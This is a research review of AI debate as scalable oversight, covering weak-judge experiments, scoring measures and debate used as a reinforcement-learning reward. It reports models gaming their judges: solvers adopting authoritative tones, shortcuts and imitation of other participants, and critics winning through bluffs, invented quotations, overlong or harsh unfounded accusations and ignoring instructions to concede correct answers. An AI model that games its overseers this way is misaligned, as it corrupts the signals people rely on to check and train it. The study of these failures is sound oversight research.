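In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model, the proposer, answer a question. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the answer, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. The two copies then exchanged rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was correct. The instructions described a collaborative review that both sides could win if the answer was right and the critic endorsed it. The team based this setup on Kenton and colleagues' open debate, which also let one debater choose its answer but required the other to disagree.

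The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer with no critic. In another condition, the judge saw the answer without any further argument. In almost every comparison, each pair of models worked from the same stored answers, so score differences come mostly from what else the judge read.

The team used nearly 1,000 programming competition problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In the puzzles, a model works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one, and every cell has to be right. The judge always saw the whole problem, so it could in principle have checked everything itself.

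### Macro-F1

Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. The team therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct answers and how well it handles wrong ones. Each group gets a score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. In the score for correct answers, correct answers that the judge accepts are hits, wrong answers it accepts are false alarms, and correct answers it rejects are misses. In the score for wrong answers, wrong answers it rejects are hits, correct answers it rejects are false alarms, and wrong answers it accepts are misses.

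Suppose three judges each assess the same 100 answers, of which 70 are correct:

| Invented judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Lenient | 65 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 75% | 0.64 |
| Stricter | 58 of 70 | 13 of 30 | 75% | 0.70 |

The lenient judge's F1 score is 130/(130 + 20 + 5), or 0.84, on correct answers and 20/(20 + 5 + 20), or 0.44, on wrong answers. The stricter judge makes the same number of mistakes, but they are split more evenly between correct and wrong answers, and this alone raises its macro-F1 by six points.

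### Gains for three pairs out of five

The solve rates below are how often each model gets the task right when it works alone. The last three columns give the judge's macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
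| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 16 points with the Opus models, and by 14 with the Gemini models and the larger Qwen pair. Debate and consultancy did not differ significantly for the other two pairs, where the study could probably have detected a gain of three to five points.

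Judges were also more accurate with debate than when they saw only the answer, by 15 to 19 points for the three successful pairs and by at most one point for the others. This comparison matters more because it is the closest to Kenton and colleagues' comparison of debate with an unaided judge, which showed little or no gain. The two aren't identical, since judging another model's answer can be much easier than producing one. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles itself but correctly judged about 76% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without help.

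Compared with consultancy, debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer in 18% of all its verdicts after consultancy and 8% after debate, and it almost never rejected a correct answer after either. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful kind of improvement if the verdict will be used as a reward.

Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. With no critic present, this led Qwen3.5-35B to reject correct programs. A simpler prompt raised its consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed its debate score, so debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7. The team considers 7 more reliable, but didn't repeat the logic experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there could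 also be too high.

The choice of problems also calls for some caution, because the team settled on its final question sets after seeing debate fail on another one. It abandoned several sets, some because the models had nearly mastered them and others because the answer keys were unreliable. In an earlier experiment on one of the abandoned sets, BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after debate, against 30% when they saw only the program. The team reasonably blamed the tests. A review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task, for example, describes a range of dates that includes both ends, but its test requires a count that is one day short.

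### Does the measure favour debate?

On the forum where the team posted its results, Julian Michael objected that F1 is higher when a judge's verdicts are balanced. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so debate could score higher on F1 even if the judge learned nothing from it. Michael compared two judges who guess at random, one accepting half the answers and the other 90%, and gave their scores as 0.5 and 0.18. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the second judge's macro-F1 is about 0.40, but the objection holds in principle.

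Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how much of the gain this effect could explain. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted 79% of programs after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges who accepted programs at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, compared with the actual difference of 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A judge that guesses at random scores zero on average, however often it accepts an answer. On this measure, debate's lead stayed significant wherever it had been significant on macro-F1.

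Michael had also asked for plain accuracy. On that measure, debate beat consultancy by 10.9 percentage points for the Opus models, 10.8 for the Gemini models and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. For the other two pairs, the lead was about one point and not significant. So the objection doesn't overturn the result, but readers who take the macro-F1 figures for percentages of correct verdicts will overestimate the gains.

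Michael's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a method that lets the critic agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and that scalable oversight requires a test in which the debaters really oppose each other. The team accepted that its debates weren't adversarial and said it wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate with training.

### When criticism helps the judge

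The team proposes that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge also has to check the critic's claims, because otherwise a good objection is wasted.

One programming problem shows how this can work. The task is to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which a certain total equals a requested number. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5. The proposer's program rejected only requests below 3, so it would try to build trees that can't exist. Working alone, the judge reran the sample cases, which all worked, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried a request for a total of 3 and rejected the program.

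With gpt-oss, the judge had a similar opportunity and missed it. The critic noticed that a program failed when its input was zero, but wrongly said it printed 0. It actually printed 4, and the right output was 1. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly said the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common such behaviour was, the team had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and note whether the judge did any checking of its own. Judges in the three successful pairs did so in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. No person checked Claude's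 labels, so the contrasts are more reliable than the exact percentages.

The successful judges may have been less independent than those figures suggest. After they read a critic, their macro-F1 was within about three points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues say that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability and that the judge is likely just rubber-stamping. If so, a developer could get much the same labels by asking the critic for its verdict, without a judge. That works only as long as the critic is trying to be right, and these experiments gave it no reason to mislead anyone.

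The judge and critic in each pair also came from the same model family. A commenter suggested that this might help the judge follow the critic's arguments, or might make both miss the same errors. The team thought the second effect more likely and planned to test judges and critics from different families.

### Five pairs are too few to test the explanation

Both proposed conditions hold for all three successful pairs and fail for the other two. The data therefore can't show whether each condition is necessary, or whether a critic with a real advantage could help a judge that never checks anything. The successful pairs are also the most capable, so the five results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that debate starts to work once models are good enough at everything. Both logic pairs succeeded but only one of the three code pairs did, so the kind of task might also matter.

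Another experiment partly separates these explanations. The team replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had produced the debates. Without a critic, the stronger judge scored 0.80, up from 0.66, but its score with debate was almost the same as the weaker judge's, at 0.84. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. If only general capability mattered, a better judge should have gained at least as much from debate. The result fits the idea that debate helps in proportion to the critic's advantage over the judge, though it comes from a single set of transcripts.

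It also complicates the claim that early debate experiments failed because of weak judges, since here a better judge benefited no more from the same debates. Above a certain level of judge ability, the critic's ability seems to have been the limit.

### What the compute check measured

A debate uses more computation than a consultancy because a second copy of the strong model has to read the answer and write speeches. To check whether this explained the gain, the team ran two consultants instead of one on the programming problems. They report a non-significant change of +2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and a significant change of −5.6 points for the smaller pair.

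These figures are the difference between two consultants and one, not between two consultants and debate. For the larger pair, double consultancy scored 0.72 and debate 0.83 on nearly the same problems, so most of the gap between single consultancy and debate remained. The smaller pair had no such gap, so its result can't show what caused debate's advantage.

Even for the larger pair, the check is limited. Each consultant wrote and defended its own answer, and the judge gave a separate verdict on each, so the extra computation produced another answer, whereas the critic had used it to examine an existing one. (In the NYU study of trained debaters, the judge compared the two consultants' cases directly.) A closer control would let a model spend the same extra computation examining the proposer's answer without writing a critique for the judge. Simplifying the judge's prompt, which took no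 extra computation, had raised consultancy by about eight points, four times as much as adding the second consultant did.

Rebuttals also used extra computation and brought no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the smallest Qwen pair, they changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejecting the answer to accepting it, but macro-F1 did not improve.

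### The later results on mathematics

In June 2026 the team added three sets of competition mathematics problems, with 721 to 745 problems for each pair. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

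Debate significantly beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. The gpt-oss pair had gained nothing from debate on programming problems, so whether models are strong enough to benefit from debate seems to depend on the task.

These successes are weaker than the earlier ones because consultancy was a poor baseline. All three judges did worse after hearing the consultant than after seeing only the answer. Compared with seeing only the answer, debate raised the score by five points for the larger Qwen pair, made no difference for gpt-oss, and lowered the score by five points for the smallest pair. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by about 15 points in macro-F1 but by only 2.5 percentage points in accuracy.

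In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues doubted that mathematics graded on the final answer was a fair test, because models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems too recent for them to have memorised. A critic who exposes such a step may lead the judge to reject an answer that the key marks as correct.

### Choosing the most damaging criticism

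If better critics make debate more useful, selecting stronger criticisms should help. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with best-of-N selection on 28 problems: programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, puzzles from an earlier version of ARC, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each problem and 50 critiques of each answer. The critics were told never to concede, unlike those in the Elasky study. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

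For each answer, the team calculated the score it would get if the critic used the most damaging of several critiques, then selected the answer with the highest score. They measured success by whether that answer was correct, which is closer to the aim of training than the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

Selecting answers by the judge's score, with no critic, raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the selected answers received higher scores from the judge but were correct less often. This is reward hacking, produced by selection instead of training. Adding a critic that wrote unselected critiques stopped the reward hacking and raised accuracy. A rebuttal by the proposer improved results further on the programming problems and puzzles but worsened them on the Lean proofs.

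In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, whereas selecting the most damaging critiques added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. The extra critiques therefore helped mainly by making a noisy judge more consistent.

This seems to count against the claim that debaters were too weak, but selection can only find a good critique if the model sometimes writes one. Harder selection helped on five of the ten programming problems because the best critiques contained a numerical counterexample that the others lacked. On at least one other problem, no critique contained a working counterexample, and selection made things worse. The critics also had to write without thinking first, so they often raised false objections before reaching a real one.

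One critique that the group presents as a success contains an error. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the formula gives 6. The critique put the true value at 4, but it is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique was still right that the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence in the answer dropped to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it could hardly have noticed the critique's mistake.

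The experiment used 28 problems, most of them chosen because Sonnet usually failed them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from stronger critics. Arcadia Alignment also warns that selection can't reproduce everything that happens in reinforcement learning, such as a model learning a trick that fools the judge on many different questions.

### Stronger debaters and a judge left behind

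If debaters become more capable and the judge doesn't, oversight has to bridge a wider gap, though the weak-models defence usually treats more capable debaters as good news. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. Each player's Elo rating in a particular game depends on its general capability. The rating is flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises as the model improves, and flattens again once further ability brings no advantage.

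The lower flat stretch corresponds to the weak-models defence, because debaters there are too incompetent for their results to be good evidence about debate. On the rising part, the result depends on how far ahead the opponent is. The team estimated how often nested oversight would succeed, meaning a chain in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. With an overall gap of 400 Elo points, at which the weaker side would win about one game in eleven in a direct contest, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. These are projections from fitted curves and can't be compared with a judge's accuracy on a set of questions, but they are a reason to doubt that stronger debaters will help if the judge stays the same.

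Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weak judges with much stronger debaters. They used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and exactly one was correct. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debates, each expert defended its original answer for five turns. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the crux of their dispute and could adopt each other's answer.

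| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better expert | 64.6% |

Judges' accuracy was 30 points higher with debate because their options were narrowed to two. The arguments apparently added nothing, since picking one of the two experts at random would have scored 50%. The judges did better when the experts never responded to each other. The newer pair of experts, GLM and Kimi, were no more helpful as debaters. Judges averaged 46.3% with them and 52.2% with the older pair, though on different questions.

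Disagreement resolution did best of the four methods that used a judge, mainly because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their answer. This is a reasonable way to get answers from honest experts, which the researchers assume they have, but it offers little protection against an expert who is trying to deceive the judge.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge for the first pair of experts. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger groups of judges. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the Elasky study's conclusion that a judge needs some minimum ability to use an argument between stronger models.

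### Which version of the defence this supports

The Elasky study is the best evidence so far that more capable models can make debate useful on tasks where the judge can see everything the debaters see. Its judges were clearly weaker than the debaters at solving the tasks, and debate produced large gains over both consultancy and showing the judge only the answer. Nobody had trained these models to debate, so the study also weakens the claim that earlier experiments failed for lack of debate training, at least when the critic can choose its side.

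These results suggest that the judge has to be good enough to use a criticism, and the critic has to see errors that the judge would miss. Qwen3.5-35B served in both roles on the same programming problems. As a judge, it improved considerably with criticism from the 122B model. As a critic, it was less than one point better at classifying answers than the 4B judge it was supposed to help, and debate did not help that judge. Making only the debaters stronger might have fixed this, but experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that small judges can do no better than guessing even when the debaters are strong.

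None of these studies repeated the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues with newer models. The Elasky team changed the critic's role, the tasks and the measure as well as the models, so a comparison with the 2024 results can't separate their effects. Allowing the critic to agree is probably the most important change, because a critic that has to attack every answer gives the judge no hint about which ones are wrong. But Arcadia's critics did have to attack, and adding one still led to better answers on the programming problems.

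## Debate used as a reinforcement-learning signal

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured the judge's accuracy. The NYU team trained its debaters for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but it too tested whether the judge got more verdicts right. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate as a way to train a model, and a developer who uses it that way mainly wants the model's own answers to improve. In 2026 two teams trained models on debate verdicts about mathematics problems, and the models' answers improved in both experiments. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before in one experiment but became much less reliable in the other. A smaller study of a more elaborate form of debate found almost no learning.

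A judge may be right about most of a fixed set of transcripts, but a model trained on its verdicts will drift towards the cases the judge gets wrong. Even a poor judge, though, can improve a model's answers if it favours right ones a little more often than wrong ones.

Google DeepMind researchers explain in a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that, as in the 2018 proposal, only the model's first answer matters once training is over. The critic is there to make the training signal more accurate, and it may even lie as long as the first answers get better.

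### How a model learns to fool its judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can use RLAIF for tasks where no program can check the work, such as summarization or open-ended research, and it costs far less than human ratings.

The weakness is reward hacking. The judge makes systematic errors, and an answer that exploits one scores as well as a correct answer, often with less effort. Lambert, in slides for a 2026 course on RLHF, describes the usual pattern, in which the model gets better at the real task early in training and then gets worse. In the DeepMind experiments, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse, so a developer without an answer key would not have noticed the decline.

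The DeepMind team also repeated its training with a fifth of the questions. A model trained on correct answers then did noticeably worse on new questions, while a model trained on the judge's scores was still rated nearly as highly by the judge on new questions as before. The team's explanation is that hacking generalises more easily because a judge has much the same blind spots on every question, whereas each mathematics problem needs somewhat different skills.

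### One model as solver and critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes from a team that includes several researchers from DeepMind's 2024 study of weak judges. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged. They trained on half the problems and held out the other half for validation. They used an answer key to measure how many final answers were right, but not to train the model in either the debate runs or the baseline.

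The judge saw each problem in full. Working alone, it solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

In a debate, the model first acts as the solver, reasoning privately and then writing a solution. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

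The solver and the critic share one set of weights, so the model learns both roles at once. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it from the model, and continues each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update, so about half of each batch trains solutions and the other half trains critiques.

The baseline is ordinary RLAIF, with the same solver and judge but no critic. A third run trains a solver directly on the answer key. It gives a rough ceiling for the other two methods, which rely on a fallible judge because they are meant for cases where the right answers aren't available.

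### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To see whether the model was fooling the judge, the team tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones as training went on. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

- TP (true positives) is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers that it rejects.
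- FP (false positives) is the number of wrong answers that it accepts.
- FN (false negatives) is the number of correct answers that it rejects.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The team counts a falling MCC as reward hacking.

Suppose a solver gets 70 answers out of 100 right both early and late in training, but learns to present them more persuasively:

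| Invented example | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 72% | 92% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The early MCC is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) divided by √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or 1,260/2,058. By the end, the reward has risen by 20 points, although the solver is no better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy drops by only ten points, because most answers are correct and it still accepts those. The MCC falls by more than half, because the judge now accepts nearly everything and its verdicts carry little information.

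### A small gain that lasted

These are the highest accuracies that each method reached on the validation problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF baseline) | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Training with the answer key gained 4.7 points over the baseline, and training with debate gained 2.1. Debate therefore achieved about 45% of the answer key's gain, a ratio the team calls the performance gap recovered.

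That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is one small number divided by another. The ceiling comes from a single training run, whose accuracy has a lower confidence bound of 75.9%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap. If debate's own accuracy were at its lower bound of 73.7%, the figure would be about 23%. The team puts the probability that debate's peak is higher at 99.9%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

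How the team picked the peaks may also have helped debate slightly. They used the same validation results to find each run's best point and to score it. The debate runs stayed near their best for much longer than the others, which gave them more chances of scoring high by chance.

After the peak, accuracy under the baseline soon fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the MCC held up for much longer. The team considers this durability more important than the two extra points. That seems right, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks without an answer key, which makes a method that needs stopping at the right moment hard to use.

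Without a critic, the solver learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts, and imitate the other participants in its own solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's steps.

In one problem from late in the baseline's training, nine letters arrive one at a time on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible in the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, which gives 128 orders, and stated several times that this was correct. The judge went through the same steps and agreed. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at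 any point in the afternoon or could already have been typed.

A critic caught a comparable mistake in a debate run. The problem asks for the minimum of an expression, and the solver based its answer on the assumption that a sum could reach a boundary value. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no permitted numbers produce that value. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. The solver's answer of about 15.86 was so close to the true minimum of about 15.97 that the number itself would not have looked suspicious.

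### The debate runs learned more slowly

Differences in training make the debate runs harder to compare with the baseline. Two roles that learn at the same time can destabilise each other, so the team cut the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) in the debate runs to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each debate batch trained solutions. The solver in a debate run had therefore probably changed much less than the baseline's solver after the same number of steps, and it may have hacked the judge less partly for that reason. The three baseline runs differ in their random seeds, and the paper reports no baseline at the lower rate.

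Some of the evidence suggests that slower learning isn't the whole explanation. A baseline that merely learned at a quarter of the speed should reach about the same peak as before, only later, and then decline. Debate reached a higher one. (A lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak by itself, so this isn't conclusive.)

The debate runs also seem to have plateaued. The team matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. At first, each role did better against opponents from earlier in training, as one would expect if both were learning. After about 40% of the steps, neither role was clearly improving, and accuracy levelled off at roughly the same point.

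The solver's behaviour is another clue. If training at a quarter of the learning rate is a quarter as fast, the solver at the end of a debate run should resemble the baseline's solver about 25% of the way through. By then the baseline's solver was probably imitating the judge in most of its solutions, but the team found no such behaviour late in the debate runs. Allowing for the smaller share of each batch weakens this argument, because the comparison would then be with an earlier point in the baseline run.

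The study lacks a baseline trained at the lower rate for at least four times as many steps, so it compares slow training with a critic to fast training without one. The critic probably accounts for a good part of the difference, but how much is not yet known.

### The critic has to be kept short

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, its critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. According to the team's post, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This would be expected if the judge rejected nearly every answer, because right answers would no longer receive more reward than wrong ones.

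To fix this, the team set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over it. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless something restrains them. But they acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge.

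Even under the limits, the critic wasn't honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for votes against the solver, and it learned to pursue those votes instead. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and quibbled over the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority. In one debate, the solver correctly found both solutions to an equation, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge rechecked the algebra and dismissed the complaint.

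The team compares the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. A solution that survives such an attack deserves more confidence, but only if the judge can tell a real flaw from a forceful, unfounded accusation. The collapse in the runs without word limits suggests that this judge often couldn't.

In another experiment, the team trained a critic with the answer key while keeping the solver fixed. When the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its first impression. This supports the weak-models defence more as a claim about weak judges than about weak debaters, because the critic could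 learn to recognise errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them.

### Weaker judges and fixed critics

If debate makes up for a judge's weakness, a weaker judge should benefit more from it. The team weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly work out the problems itself. They then compared three formats, in which the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with a critique, or the solution with a critique and the solver's rebuttal.

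The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

This is some of the better evidence that rebuttals can be useful, since most earlier experiments found no effect from them. The transcripts are less encouraging, because with the weaker judge the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations, and the solver answered with emphatic accusations of its own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. The team calls this a tentative positive sign and says it had hoped for different behaviour from both players.

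The team also told the solver to give a wrong final answer and, in some of the weak-judge runs, told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Training overrode the solver's instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error, and peak accuracy was close to that of a normal run. The misleading critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse with that critic, but the solver still improved about as much. As the researchers say, an instruction is a mild test. A model that already has a hidden aim from earlier training might not drop it so readily.

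In preliminary runs, showing the judge criticism from critics that weren't being trained gave results about the same as the baseline's or worse. The team concludes that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Debates that allowed a draw did no better, and neither did two methods without a critic. In one, the judge compared pairs of solutions, and the solver hacked the judge faster than before. In the other, the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, and its performance peaked lower and then declined quickly.

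The result for fixed critics seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, which gained little from selecting the most damaging critiques. Both findings could be correct, because reinforcement learning can teach a solver a trick that gets past a fixed critic on every problem, which best-of-N selection can't do. Arcadia Alignment suggested that optimising the critic might help only once the solver had begun to exploit a fixed one. But the DeepMind runs with fixed critics were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them, so this explanation is still a guess.

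### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year with smaller models and got a different result. They used the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta. In the short format, the judge read a proposed solution and a critique. In the long format, the solver then replied to the critique, and the critic replied last. The team compared both formats against a solver that had no critic and a solver trained on the correct answers.

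Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, the solver without a critic improved least, both debate formats did better, and training on correct answers did best, as the team had expected. When the judge was another copy of the Qwen model, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge classified answers almost perfectly from the start.

But the weak judge's verdicts got worse. In the long format, its share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Often it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. With the stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly and less severely.

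An invented example shows how answers can keep improving in these conditions. Suppose 80% of the solver's answers are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). The critic then becomes so harsh that the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its accuracy falls to 42% (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9). But a right answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for being right.

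The training method makes this more likely. It samples eight attempts at a problem and rewards each one for doing better than the group's average, so a drop in acceptance that affects all eight equally makes no difference. In the example, though, the advantage of a right answer shrank from 50 points to 20. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected everything, the model would have nothing to learn from. This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

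Wells and colleagues described their results as "signs of life" and listed several reasons for caution. The published curves come from a single random seed. The team was hoping for a positive result and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the solver without a critic. They also hadn't tested the effect of a note in the debaters' instructions about seeking the truth, or compared their results with those from a fixed critic.

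### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

Both experiments found that debate training can improve a model's answers, but their results differ on whether it protects the judge. DeepMind's researchers think the results differ because Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems. Wells and colleagues limited each piece of writing, including private reasoning, to 768 tokens, which the DeepMind team suspects was a way to weaken the model and leave it room to improve. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and its training updated all of the model's weights.

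Easy problems could well encourage spurious criticism. If most solutions are right and the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects one, it can often earn a reward only by inventing errors.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, in which the critic always gains from a rejection, isn't penalised for a false accusation, and speaks last. They suggest penalising criticism that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. These flaws can't fully explain the difference, though, because DeepMind's critic also gained from every rejection and spoke last in the main experiment.

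The limit on length is a better candidate explanation. The critic in the MATH experiment could write up to 768 tokens, several times DeepMind's limit. When DeepMind set no such limit, its critic dominated the judge too. The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B was probably easier to sway than a newer model that reasons at length, and DeepMind's own judge was easily swayed once the team stopped it from reasoning. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

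Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell in the DeepMind study, but only rose in Wells and colleagues' MATH experiment, perhaps because their runs were short. Since there was no collapse for debate to prevent, their results can't confirm or refute DeepMind's main finding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises the two studies by calling debate a promising training protocol that still lacks a way to prevent exploitation of the judge.

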